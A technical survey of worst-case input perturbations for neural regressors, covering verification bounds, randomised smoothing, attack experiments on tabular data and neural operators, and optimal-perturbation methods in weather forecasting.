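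Dividing the feasible set into parts, bounding each one and taking the largest result can tighten a loose bound. Each part is smaller, so the straight lines fit better and more ReLU inputs keep the same sign throughout. Branch and bound repeats this, discarding any part whose upper bound is below the largest deviation already found and dividing the rest further.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) distinguishes splitting the input range from splitting individual neurons. Splitting the three neurons in the example divides the range at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The network is exactly linear on each of the four pieces, and the largest deviations on them are 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 1. The upper bound is therefore 1.5. Running the network at e = 0.5 gives a lower bound of 1.5, so the worst case is exactly 1.5.

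Repeatedly halving the input range also tightens the bound. On the half from −1 to 0, every ReLU is off and the deviation is at most 1. On the half from 0 to 1, linear relaxation gives a bound of 5.5. Splitting that half at 0.5 reduces the bound to 1.5 on each part. Interval bounds would be much looser even with the four exact pieces, because on the piece from 0.6 to 1 they still allow a deviation of 1 + 6 − 2 + 4 = 9.

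| Method | Largest deviation of the three-ReLU network |
|---|---|
| Linearised candidates, run on the network | at least 1.0 |
| Twenty fixed-size steps | at least 1.5 |
| Product of layer norms | at most 41 |
| Exact Lipschitz constant | at most 11 |
| Intervals | at most 11 |
| Linear relaxation | at most 8 |
| Linear relaxation, split at 0 | at most 5.5 |
| Linear relaxation, split at 0 and 0.5 | at most 1.5 |
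| Linear relaxation, split at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 | at most 1.5 |

The choice of split matters when there are many inputs, because halving each of ten inputs once creates 1,024 boxes. Li and colleagues describe a rule that splits the input with the largest |a_i| times its range, where a_i is the slope of the current linear bound with respect to that input. Neuron splits depend on how many neurons can switch, not on how many inputs there are, but the search tree can still grow exponentially, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) points out. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses the linear bounds to cut away parts of a region before splitting it. In the example, the bounds for α = 0 and α = 1 on the half from 0 to 1 are 11x and 10 − 9x. A deviation above 1.5 is therefore possible only between about 0.136 and 0.944, and the search can ignore the rest.

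### Verifiers for real-valued outputs

Much of this software was developed for classifiers, but the bounds are on a network's numerical outputs, so they also apply to regressors. *Verified SHAP* (2026) defines interval and linear bound propagation for networks with any number of real-valued outputs. To show that one output stays within t of y, a verifier proves the inequalities T(x + e) − y ≤ t and y − T(x + e) ≤ t.

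α,β-CROWN can also bound the whole objective. It accepts any function built from supported operations, which include matrix multiplication, absolute values, squares, square roots, sums and maxima. An analyst can put Σ^(1/2) in front of the network as an extra linear layer, add the subtraction of y and the q-norm for q = 1, 2 or ∞ behind it, and let the verifier optimise over u. For p = ∞, the feasible set in u is a box, which is the type of set that the verifier requires. In optimisation mode it returns the best point found, and its certified bounds indicate how far that point may be from the optimum.

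To check a fixed limit, Li and colleagues recommend starting with a gradient search, since one perturbation that exceeds the limit is enough to disprove it. If the search finds none, they recommend linear relaxation on the whole set, and then branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts. α,β-CROWN processes tens of thousands of these parts at once on a graphics processor. If time runs out, the result is "unknown".

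Several other verifiers are available. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) compares tools from eight teams on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, run on hardware of equal cost.

### Balls and ellipsoids

For p = 2, the feasible set in u is a ball. Li and colleagues handle sets that aren't boxes by enclosing them in a box and proving that every point in the box is either outside the set or within the limit. This is valid but can waste effort on points outside the set. With ten inputs, the ball fills only 0.25% of the smallest box around it.

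Bounding the network on the box is looser still. The corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, and *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the resulting bounds can be too large by the same factor. Its method keeps the slope of the linear bound and uses an argument from semidefinite programming to tighten the constant term for the ball, adding only one parameter per layer.

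A small example is T(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) at x = 0 with δ = 1. On the square surrounding the unit disc, linear upper bounds on the two terms give T(x) ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1, which reaches 1.707 on the disc. SDP-CROWN replaces the constant 1 with 0.707, which lowers the bound to 1.414. This bound is exact because T attains it at x₁ = x₂ = 0.707. The method extends to ellipsoids, but absorbing Σ^(1/2) into the first layer also turns an ellipsoid into a ball.

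Chiu and colleagues' tests on image classifiers show how much the method of bounding matters. They retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz constants. For the largest, with 2.47 million parameters, they measured the share of 200 images that each method could prove to be correctly classified under every allowed perturbation:

| Method | Images |
|---|---|
| Linear relaxation (α-CROWN) | 2.5% |
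| The same with neuron splits (β-CROWN) | 5% |
| Product of layer norms | 47.5% |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% |
| Upper limit from gradient search | 72.5% |

The sophisticated methods designed for boxes did far worse here than a simple product of norms. Even with SDP-CROWN, 9% of the images remain undecided, because the gradient search found no damaging perturbation and the certificate could not exclude one. On a small digit classifier, a full semidefinite relaxation came within one percentage point of the limit from gradient search, but it took about 0.3 hours per image. SDP-CROWN took 2.5 seconds per image and fell 21.5 points short of that limit.

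### Certificates for a smoothed regressor

Another approach, randomised smoothing, replaces the regressor T with a function g that is easier to certify. The value g(x) is the average of T(x + noise) over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every input. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, prove a bound on how much a perturbation can change g's output, but the bound does not cover the original network T.

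The basic version follows from a short argument. Shifting the input by e shifts the noise distribution, so g(x + e) − g(x) is the covariance between T(x + noise) and the ratio of the shifted density to the original one. A covariance is at most the product of two standard deviations. If C is the variance of T(x + noise) and ‖e‖₂ ≤ R, this gives

|g(x + e) − g(x)| ≤ √C · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1)

The higher-order version also uses the gradient G of g at x. It separates out the part of T that is linear in the noise, whose contribution is at most R‖G‖₂, and applies the covariance argument only to the remainder:

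|g(x + e) − g(x)| ≤ R‖G‖₂ + √(C − σ²‖G‖₂²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²)

For the three-ReLU network at x = 0 with σ = 0.5 and R = 1, the basic bound is 4.19 and the higher-order bound is 2.27. The actual largest change in g is about 1.05, because averaging flattens the peak. At e = 0.5, g is about 0.58 and T is 1.5. If the peak's half-width shrinks to 0.001, the certificate for g falls to 1.13 but the largest deviation of T is still 1.5, so the certificate does not bound the deviation of T.

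Zhang and Frank tested a tighter version that also uses known limits on the output. For a network that predicts how far a handwritten digit has been rotated, they certified that the smoothed prediction stays within 10 degrees for perturbations up to a mean 2-norm of 0.210, compared with 0.120 for α-smoothing, an earlier method that counts how many noisy predictions fall in an acceptable range. For a network that estimates ages from faces, with a tolerance of six years, the tighter version reached 2.15 and α-smoothing reached 0.82.

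These radii are usually conservative. In a separate test on digits with σ = 0.5, a gradient search typically needed a perturbation about 3.4 times the certified radius to exceed the tolerance. For two of the 100 digits, however, it found a perturbation inside the certified radius that exceeded the tolerance. The certificate holds only with high probability, because it relies on estimates of C and ‖G‖₂ from random samples and its confidence intervals are exact only in the limit of many samples.

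The theorem covers one output and the plain 2-norm. Using noise with covariance σ²Σ extends it to the weighted 2-norm, because this noise has the same variance in every direction of u. Erdemir and colleagues smoothed classifiers with correlated noise in a similar way. Adding |g(x) − y| to the bound gives a bound on the distance from y. The guarantee is useful only to someone who deploys g, which requires running the original network many times for every prediction.

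## What have experiments on tabular data and physical simulation found?

In tests on tabular data, perturbations computed from the Jacobian moved predictions roughly 2 to 18 times as far as random noise of the same size. These figures are lower bounds on the worst case. In tests on networks that replace physical simulations, the choice of reference output sometimes mattered more than the perturbation budget.

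### Gupta and colleagues' four datasets

Gupta and colleagues tested their two-step method on the flight data and three public datasets. The public datasets cover the hourly output of a power plant (9,568 records, 4 inputs), quality scores for red wine (1,599 records, 11 inputs) and the age of abalone, a shellfish (4,177 records, 8 inputs). All the networks are fully connected and use ReLUs. The power plant network has hidden layers of 10 and 6 neurons, the wine network has hidden layers of 100, 100, 100 and 10, and the abalone network has four hidden layers of 256.

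For comparison, they added Gaussian, uniform or binary noise, rescaled to meet the same limit on the norm. They report three averages over the test records:

- the error relative to the true value;
- the fooling error, which is the change in the prediction itself;
- a relative measure called SMAPE, which divides the growth in a record's error by the average of its errors before and after. It ranges from 0 to 2 and leaves out records whose error shrank.

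The table gives the first two for p = q = 2 and a budget of 0.1.

| Data | Error, no perturbation | Error, Gaussian noise | Error, attack | Fooling error, Gaussian noise | Fooling error, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 0.0064 | 0.0065 | 0.0103 | 0.0013 | 0.0040 |
| Red wine | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Abalone | 1.68 | 1.68 | 2.40 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Flights | 0.0092 | 0.0096 | 0.0209 | 0.0026 | 0.0118 |

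On the flight data, the attack more than doubled the mean error, while Gaussian noise raised it by 4%. The paper gives no units for these errors, so readers cannot convert them into minutes.

The mean errors understate the effect of noise on individual predictions. The attack increased the mean flight error by 0.0117, about 29 times the 0.0004 increase from noise, but it moved the predictions only 4.5 times as far as noise did. Noise pushes a prediction towards the true value about as often as away from it, so most of its effect cancels in the average. The attack tries both e and −e and keeps the more damaging one. By the triangle inequality, its mean error can be at most the unperturbed error plus the fooling error. In all eight tests with p = 2, the mean error was within about 3% of this limit, so the attack pushed nearly every prediction away from the true value.

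SMAPE has the opposite bias, because it excludes the records whose predictions improved under noise. On the flight data, it is 0.45 for Gaussian noise and 0.96 for the attack, a much smaller gap than between the mean errors.

Doubling the budget from 0.1 to 0.2 raised the fooling error from 0.0118 to 0.0240 for flights and from 0.0040 to 0.0080 for the power plant. For abalone, where the budgets were 0.05 and 0.1, it rose from 0.36 to 0.72. These three networks are therefore close to linear along the attack directions. For wine the error rose by a smaller factor, from 0.12 to 0.21.

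An attack can miss the worst perturbation even when the deviation it causes grows almost linearly with the budget. In the three-ReLU example from the previous sections, the linearised candidates cause a deviation of 1 at a budget of 1 and 2 at a budget of 2. This growth is exactly proportional, but the true maximum at a budget of 1 is 1.5. Gupta and colleagues do not report comparing their attack with a long gradient search from many starting points, which might have found larger deviations.

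### How weak is random noise?

For a linear network with one output and gradient g, a perturbation of length δ changes the prediction by δ‖g‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and g. The worst perturbation has a cosine of 1. For a random direction in n dimensions, the squared cosine averages 1/n, and for large n the cosine is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n. Its average absolute value is therefore about

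√(2/(πn))

This is about 0.25 for 10 inputs, 0.08 for 100 and 0.03 for 784, the number of pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit. Drawing more noise samples helps little, because even with 14 inputs a random direction reaches 90% of the worst case only about once in 200,000 draws.

For a linear network, the ratio is the same for every record, so it should also hold for average fooling errors. The table compares it with the ratios of fooling error under Gaussian noise to fooling error under attack in Gupta and colleagues' results.

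| Data | Inputs | Predicted ratio | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 4 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Red wine | 11 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Abalone | 8 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Flights | 14 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Binary noise moves every input by the same amount, which is 0.1 under an infinity-norm limit of 0.1 and 0.1/n under a 1-norm limit of 0.1, where n is the number of inputs. In a nearly linear network, the two fooling errors should therefore differ by a factor of n. For the flight data, the errors are 0.0099 and 0.00072, a factor of 13.75. This supports a count of 14 inputs, including the four categorical ones.

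Gupta and colleagues do not clearly state whether their weighting matrix Σ was diagonal, which for their standardised inputs is the identity, or a full covariance. The fit in the flight result suggests the identity, because a full covariance could let the attack move correlated inputs further together than the noise did, and the ratio would then usually differ from the prediction. The fit doesn't rule out a full covariance whose effects happened to balance. In either case, the experiments cannot isolate the effect of covariance because they have no unweighted control.

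On the wine data, noise did better than predicted. The attack's fooling error also grew by less than the budget did, so curvature may have made the Jacobian at the original record a poor guide. If so, a stronger search might find perturbations that do much more damage.

The abalone result does not fit, because a ratio of 0.07 would require more than 100 inputs. A full covariance could explain only part of the gap. Abalone measurements such as length and weight rise together, but even if the seven continuous inputs were perfectly correlated, the attack would gain a factor of at most √7 ≈ 2.6, and the ratio would still be about 0.11. Curvature is an unlikely explanation because the attack's fooling error doubled when the budget doubled. A mistake in scaling the noise would produce such a gap, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether there was one.

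Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure robustness with random noise alone. They add Gaussian noise to the test data and find the smallest θ for which the mean squared error stays at or below θ with 95% probability. The noise is proportional to each input's standard deviation, as with a diagonal Σ. Both of their regression datasets have 31 records and a single input. A single input can only increase or decrease, so random noise is very likely to include the worse direction. The same method would give little information about the worst case for a regressor with hundreds of inputs.

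### Other norms and spectral normalisation

Gupta and colleagues also attacked the flight network with p = q = 1 and p = q = ∞. The network has one output, so only p matters. At a budget of 0.1 the results were:

| p | Mean error | Fooling error, attack | Fooling error, strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0185 | 0.0095 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.0209 | 0.0118 | 0.0027 |
| ∞ | 0.0311 | 0.0220 | 0.0099 |

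The 1-norm attack, which changes only one whitened coordinate, achieves 81% of the fooling error of the 2-norm attack. The infinity-norm attack can change all the coordinates by 0.1 at once, but its fooling error is only 2.3 times that of the 1-norm attack. The predictions therefore depend mostly on a few inputs.

Spectral normalisation is a way to train less sensitive networks. For a network with m layers and a target Lipschitz constant L, it keeps the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix at or below L^(1/m), so the product of these values is at most L. At a budget of 0.1, it reduced the fooling error from 0.12 to 0.017 for wine, from 0.72 to 0.23 for abalone and from 0.0118 to 0.0091 for flights, but only from 0.0040 to 0.0039 for the power plant.

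A low fooling error is not an improvement if the network has become less accurate. Gupta and colleagues do not report the normalised networks' errors on unperturbed data, but the flight results suggest that accuracy fell. The fooling error fell by 23%, while SMAPE fell by 46%, from 0.91 to 0.49 (the main results give 0.96, not 0.91, for the standard network). The same increase in error produces a smaller SMAPE when the original error is larger. If all records had the same error, these figures would imply that normalisation roughly doubled the error on unperturbed flights.

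In another test, they attacked only some of the inputs. Leaving out the categorical inputs hardly changed the fooling error for flights or abalone. For the power plant, attacking three of the four inputs gave a fooling error of 0.0034, compared with 0.0040 for all four. In a linear network with Σ = I, this would mean the omitted input accounts for about 28% of the squared length of the gradient, close to an equal share of 25%. They tried only one subset per dataset, which is too few to rank the inputs by sensitivity.

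### Weighted and unweighted constraints

No published study appears to compare weighted and unweighted constraints on worst-case input perturbations of a neural regressor. Erdemir and colleagues compared them for classifiers, and Scetbon and Dohmatob analysed weighted attacks on linear regression.

In the closest experiment, *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the numeric inputs of three models that predict whether credit-card customers will default. They perturbed each record 100 times and measured the root-mean-square change in the model's output. The noise was either independent across inputs or had the same correlations as the data. For each input, the standard deviation of the noise was 5% of the input's own standard deviation.

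| Model | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear model | 0.378 | 0.422 |
| Boosted trees | 0.456 | 0.521 |
| Neural network | 0.426 | 0.499 |

Correlated noise changed the neural network's output by 17% more than uncorrelated noise did. Prakash R and colleagues explain that groups of correlated inputs, such as successive monthly bills, share their influence on the prediction, and correlated noise moves them in the same direction. This matches the linear formula √(gᵀΣg). Under that formula, correlated noise would have the smaller effect on a model that relied on differences between correlated inputs. The three models ranked the same under both kinds of noise, but the experiment used only one dataset, and the task was classification rather than regression.

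*Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* (Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues, 2025) learns the weighting from the loss function. The adversary shifts the whole data distribution, and the shift can be measured with a Mahalanobis distance. The method looks for the matrix that gives the lowest worst-case loss, considering only matrices whose feasible set contains the true distribution with a required probability. Without this requirement, the method could lower the worst-case loss by excluding damaging distributions that might be real. The experiments cover portfolio choice and linear regression, and the matrix represents uncertainty from limited data, not errors in a single record.

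*Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) studies tabular regression on wine quality and house prices, but with a linear predictor. The adversary is, for example, a seller who misreports a house's features to get a higher valuation. The cosine similarity between the false and true records must stay above a threshold, but there is no norm ball around the true record. Multiplying every entry by ten leaves the cosine similarity at 1, so the constraint limits how much the record's proportions can change but not its size.

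Evidence is lacking partly because research on tabular attacks has concentrated on classifiers. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*. Their definition of an attack requires a wrong label, and their standard measure of success is the share of perturbed records that the model misclassifies. Neither applies directly to a regressor. They also criticise plain norms for tabular data, because changing a loan applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one entry but may rightly change the decision.

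### Neural operators

Sun attacked Fourier neural operators using each of three reference outputs: the network's unperturbed prediction, the solver's original answer and the solver's answer for the perturbed input. The tests covered Burgers' equation, the Navier–Stokes equations (which also describe moving fluids) and Darcy flow (fluid seeping through a porous material). The table gives the average final distance between the network's and the solver's outputs at the perturbed input, which is the correct measure of damage whichever reference the attack used.

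| System and budget | Unperturbed prediction | Solver's original answer | Solver's new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 |
| Burgers, 1 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 |
| Darcy flow, 100 changes | 0.0254 | 0.0256 | 0.0307 |
| Darcy flow, 875 changes | 0.0288 | 0.0309 | 0.0771 |
| Navier–Stokes, 8 | 65.0 | 59.6 | 126.8 |
| Navier–Stokes, 64 | 190.8 | 88.6 | 324.6 |

For Burgers' equation, the first two attacks did no more damage when the budget was raised eightfold. They found perturbations that changed the prediction, but the solver's answer changed with it. The third attack did more damage at a budget of 0.125 than either of the others did at a budget of 1. Its advantage was less consistent for small perturbations of Darcy flow inputs, where it did the most damage on 14 of 20 inputs.

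The damage found also depended on the search method. An additive search adds each gradient step to the current perturbation, while a replacement search replaces it with one on the boundary of the feasible set, in the direction of the latest gradient. Replacement reached high damage quickly on Burgers' equation and Darcy flow but fell well behind the additive search on Navier–Stokes. Sun suggests that the damaging region is narrower there, so a large jump easily leaves it. At the largest Navier–Stokes budget, a variant that used only part of the solver's gradient did more damage on average than the full version, so even the full version did not always find the maximum.

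Sun then trained networks on the perturbed inputs, generating new perturbations as the weights changed. The table shows how much a later attack increased the squared error, so lower values are better.

| Training | Burgers | Darcy flow (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.0092 | 9.7 |
| Attack from unperturbed prediction | 0.0058 | 3.9 |
| Attack from solver's original answer | 0.0056 | 3.6 |
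| Attack from solver's new answer | 0.0031 | 1.7 |
| Random changes, original answers | 0.0428 | 3.7 |
| Random changes, new answers | 0.0080 | 4.8 |

Training with the solver's new answers reduced the increase by about two thirds for Burgers' equation and by more than 80% for Darcy flow. Training on random changes paired with the original answers made the Burgers network nearly five times as vulnerable, presumably because it learned outdated answers, but the same method helped on Darcy flow. The comparison favours the third attack, because Sun measured vulnerability with the objective this attack had optimised during training, and the networks had not all trained for the same length of time. When Sun tested the Burgers networks against several attacks, training on random changes with new answers gave the lowest worst-case error on familiar inputs, and training on the solver-based attack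 gave the lowest on unfamiliar ones.

The Darcy results also show that a Jacobian norm can rank networks' robustness wrongly. The network whose error increased least under attack had the largest top singular value of H, the Jacobian of the difference between network and solver, at about 0.0024. The network without extra training had the smallest, 0.0013. For small budgets, the size of Hᵀr determines the increase in error, where r is the existing error. Hᵀr was smallest for the network that resisted attack best.

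Solver gradients use a lot of memory, so Sun trained the Navier–Stokes network for only six rounds and did not compare methods. The network's error fell on 1,015 of the 1,442 test datasets.

### Sparse changes in thermal-hydraulic networks

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) studied networks that replace a heat-exchanger simulation. Changing a very small share of the inputs, within physical limits, could make accurate networks' predictions badly wrong. Random changes of the same size to equally few inputs rarely did. All the networks performed about equally well on ordinary test data, so their accuracy there did not reveal the vulnerability.

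Roy and colleagues describe their largest error as the difference between the perturbed and unperturbed predictions. As in Sun's experiments, some of that difference may be a correct response to the changed input. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026), a follow-up on defending such networks, states that the original networks had relative errors below 0.001% on unperturbed data, but Roy and colleagues report errors of 1.3% to 1.5%. The follow-up therefore overstates how sharply accuracy fell.

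To explain why a few inputs can do so much damage, they use the lengths s_i of the Jacobian's columns, which measure how strongly each input moves the whole output. Their effective perturbation dimension is

d_eff = (s_1 + … + s_n)² / (s_1² + … + s_n²)

d_eff equals 1 if only one input matters and n if all inputs matter equally. To first order, a perturbation of 2-norm δ can do at most δ√(s_1² + … + s_n²) of damage, and changing only the most sensitive input by δ achieves at least 1/√d_eff of that limit. This follows because the sum of the squares s_i² is at most the largest s_i times the sum of all the s_i.

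A low d_eff alone does not make a network fragile. The network with the most concentrated sensitivity was not the easiest to damage, because its columns were short and its design restricted the shapes its output could take. Roy and colleagues therefore recommend checking both the concentration and the size of the sensitivities.

The same calculation applies to the flight network. With one output, s_i is the absolute value of the i-th entry of the gradient, so the infinity-norm and 2-norm attacks give the two sums in the formula. Their average fooling errors of 0.0220 and 0.0118 imply a d_eff of about 3.5. The bound guarantees that changing one input can produce at least 54% of the 2-norm attack's error, and the 1-norm attack achieved 81%.

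## How is the same problem posed for weather forecasting models?

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere, called the analysis, which meteorologists make by combining a recent short forecast with new observations. They have long asked which small error in the analysis would damage the forecast most. In the terms used so far, the analysis is the input x, its error is the perturbation e, and the forecasting model is the regressor T. The model can be a neural network or a program that solves physical equations.

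Errors in a forecast's initial state grow quickly. In *Ensemble Forecasting*, Leutbecher and Palmer (2007) used the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) to compare pairs of forecasts that started 12 hours apart but predicted the same moment. Across 180 winter cases, the difference within a pair at first doubled about every two days. After about 20 days, the two forecasts were almost as different as two randomly chosen states of the atmosphere.

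### The linearised and the full problem

Edward Lorenz introduced singular vectors to meteorology in 1965. They solve the linearised problem with p = q = 2. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2023) defines the leading singular vector as the perturbation that maximises the ratio

(Je)ᵀE(Je) / eᵀDe

where J is the linearised forecast, and the matrices D and E determine how to measure the perturbation at the start and at the end. With D = Σ^(−1), the denominator is the squared weighted norm ‖Σ^(−1/2)e‖₂². No budget appears because doubling e multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same amount. The second singular vector maximises the same ratio among perturbations that are orthogonal to the first in the D-weighted sense, and so on. Forecasters can also restrict the numerator to one region, such as the area around a storm.

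Linearising a forecast model works only for small errors and short forecasts. Mu, Duan and Wang (2003), in *Conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation and its applications*, therefore kept the full nonlinear model. They defined the conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation (CNOP) as the perturbation that changes the forecast most while satisfying a constraint, which is what "conditional" refers to. This is the budget form of the problem, with the unperturbed prediction as the reference output. The definition appeared ten years before Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples.

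| Regressor problem | Singular vector | CNOP |
|---|---|---|
| Network T | linearised forecast J | full forecasting model |
| Perturbation e | error in the analysis | error in the analysis |
| Reference output | unperturbed forecast | unperturbed forecast |
| Weighting Σ | inverse of D | part of the chosen norm |
| Budget δ | drops out of the ratio | limit on the norm |

Mu had earlier tried to maximise the growth ratio of the nonlinear model without limiting the size of the perturbation. In a nonlinear model the ratio depends on that size, so the perturbation with the highest ratio can be harmless. For example, an error of 0.01 that grows tenfold ends at 0.1, while an error of 1 that triples ends at 3. A search without a limit can also return physically impossible inputs. Mu and colleagues note that the average sea surface temperature in one region of the Pacific was never more than 6 °C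 from normal between 1900 and 1999, so a larger initial anomaly would make no physical sense.

They tested the CNOP on a model of El Niño with two variables, the anomalies in surface temperature and in the depth of the warm upper layer of the eastern Pacific. For a one-year forecast with δ = 0.20 in the model's own units, their solver found two solutions, (−0.0498, 0.1937) and (0.0295, −0.1978). By definition, both are worst perturbations only if they do equal damage. The singular vector is parallel to (−0.0573, 0.0819), at 125° to the temperature axis, compared with 104° for the first CNOP. As δ grows, the CNOP turns away from the singular vector, whose direction stays fixed. The two CNOPs are also about 6° from being exact opposites, whereas the solutions of a linearised problem always come in pairs, e and −e.

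The change of direction affected the outcome. At δ = 0.10, the first CNOP grew into an El Niño, but the singular vector of the same size did not. In this model, an El Niño is a temperature anomaly of at least 0.25 that lasts more than three months. The same difference appeared at δ = 0.12 for La Niña, the cold counterpart.

If the analysis error is at most δ and the model is perfect, the forecast error caused by the conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation (CNOP) is an upper limit on the actual forecast error. This limit holds only if the CNOP is the global maximum, and a solver may stop at a local one. Because their problem had only two variables, Mu and colleagues could check their result against a large random sample of the feasible set, and no perturbation in the sample caused a larger error.

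### The preferred metric

Meteorologists call the choice of D a choice of metric. Palmer and colleagues (1998) argued in *Singular Vectors, Metrics, and Adaptive Observations* that, in principle, the purpose determines the correct metric. Someone who studies how a fluid becomes unstable needs a different metric from a forecaster who wants to know how wrong tomorrow's forecast could be.

The forecaster's metric is the inverse of the analysis-error covariance. Leutbecher (2007), in *On the representation of initial uncertainties with multiple sets of singular vectors*, credits this point to Palmer and colleagues and to a 1997 paper by Ehrendorfer and Tribbia. With this metric, the worst perturbation grows into the direction in which forecast errors vary most, which is the reason the earlier section on weighting gave for using an error covariance. Ehrendorfer and Tribbia also showed that, for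 any k, the first k singular vectors account for more of the forecast-error variance than any other k directions could. If the singular values are 3, 2 and 1, the total variance is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, and the first two singular vectors account for 13/14 of it, or 93%.

The guarantee applies to one forecast length at a time. When Leutbecher computed singular vectors for a simple model of a wind that strengthens with height, the wavelength of the leading one rose from about 2,500 km for a 24-hour forecast to about 3,330 km for a 48-hour forecast.

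The difficulty is that nobody knows the analysis-error covariance exactly, and nobody could store it in full. ECMWF's model has about 10^9 variables, so the matrix would have 10^18 entries. The usual substitute is total energy. For errors u′ and v′ in the two horizontal wind components and T′ in temperature, its main part is the average over the region of

½(u′² + v′² + (c_p/T_r) · T′²)

where c_p is the heat capacity of air and T_r is a reference temperature. With c_p = 1,005.7 J/(kg·K) and T_r = 270 K, a temperature error of 1 K counts as much as a wind error of 1.93 m/s. The corresponding D is diagonal, so its inverse square root is trivial to compute. Palmer and colleagues concluded that energy is a reasonable first approximation for forecasting purposes.

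A diagonal energy metric has no information about where the observations are. ECMWF describes an alternative that does, based on the function that the analysis itself minimises. The matrix of second derivatives of this function is

D = B^(−1) + HᵀR^(−1)H

where B is the error covariance of the short forecast, R is that of the observations, and H converts a model state into the quantities observed. The second term increases D in well-observed directions, so the constraint allows less movement there.

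Suppose a short forecast has two patterns of error, each with variance 1. The first grows by a factor of 5, and an observation with error variance 0.25 measures it directly. The second grows by a factor of 3 and is unobserved. If the energy metric treats the two patterns alike, the first is the worst, with damage of 5δ. In the observation-based metric, D is 1 + 1/0.25 = 5 for the first pattern and 1 for the second. This limits the first pattern to a size of δ/√5 and its damage to about 2.24δ, so the second becomes the worst, with damage of 3δ.

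Barkmeijer, van Gijzen and Bouttier (1998), in *Singular vectors and estimates of the analysis error covariance matrix*, compared the singular vectors from these two metrics. Hamill, Snyder and Whitaker (2003), in *Ensemble forecasts and the properties of flow-dependent analysis-error covariance singular vectors*, went further and estimated each day's analysis errors separately, from 400 parallel analyses in a coarse global model with simulated balloon observations. The energy metric gave relatively small perturbations in the lower and middle atmosphere that tilted strongly against the wind shear. The analysis-error metric gave deep perturbations that were as wide as ordinary weather systems and strongest near the top of the troposphere, the layer that contains most weather. Hamill and colleagues note that where the two differ so much, the energy-based perturbations may be statistically unlikely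 to occur.

### Twelve cyclones in FuXi

Computing a CNOP with a physical model requires an adjoint, a separate program that carries gradients backwards through the forecast. Writing one takes years, and each iteration of the search takes a lot of computation, so earlier cyclone studies usually covered less than 48 hours. With a neural network, automatic differentiation provides the gradients. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning Weather* (Pu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compute five-day CNOPs for twelve cyclones in the western North Pacific with FuXi, a network that forecasts the global atmosphere on a 0.25-degree grid.

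The search maximizes the energy of the change in the forecast within a 10° × 10° box around the cyclone's predicted position on day five. The perturbation can alter wind and temperature, but not the surface variables, anywhere between 100° and 180° east and between the equator and 60° north, so the search must choose more than 2.5 million numbers. It starts from a random perturbation and takes 200 steps with a spectral projected gradient method, a form of projected gradient ascent that sets its step length from recent changes in the gradient. At each step, Pu and colleagues remove from the gradient all components smaller than about 200 km, because the model does not resolve them reliably.

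The energy limit is 0.4 m²/s², which is close to estimates of real analysis error. It is equivalent to a wind error of 0.89 m/s or a temperature error of 0.46 K everywhere in the region. Because energy is quadratic, the limit applies to a squared norm, so the tests from 0.05 to 1.6 m²/s² span a factor of 32 in energy but only 5.7 in amplitude.

Typhoon Chanthu (2021) was the main test case. Its CNOP shifted the forecast track more than 1,400 km towards southern China in five days. The perturbation cooled the air just south of the typhoon's centre, warmed an area about 800 km to the northwest, and changed the winds in weather systems more than 2,000 km away.

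The perturbation changed shape as the limit on its size increased, whereas a linearised problem would have given the same pattern at every limit. At 0.1 m²/s², the perturbation stayed mostly within 600 km of the cyclone and moved the track by less than 400 km. Raising the limit to 0.4 doubled the allowed amplitude but made the track shift more than 3.5 times as large. At 0.8 the shift was about 1,600 km, and at 1.6 the perturbation grew stronger in the mid-latitudes and reached a low-pressure system near 45° north. The shift increased more slowly above 0.4, perhaps partly because the objective measures the energy difference inside a box that extends only about 550 km north and south of its centre. Once the cyclone has left the box, moving it further adds little to that difference.

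The CNOP also depended on the length of the forecast. The 24-hour CNOP was concentrated near the centre, with wind changes of over 2 m/s, and its effect on the track faded after two days. The five-day CNOP spread over a much wider area. Each CNOP moved the track most at the forecast length for which Pu and colleagues had computed it. This is good evidence that the search worked as intended.

In all twelve cases, the CNOP degraded the forecast more than random noise of the same energy, but random noise is a weak comparison when there are millions of inputs. In two more demanding comparisons, the CNOP also degraded the forecast more than mixtures of itself with noise, rescaled to the same energy, as one would expect near a local maximum, and more than perturbations made from the errors of real 36-hour FuXi forecasts, which have the structure of weather. None of these tests rules out a larger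 maximum elsewhere, and Pu and colleagues do not report restarting the search from many different points.

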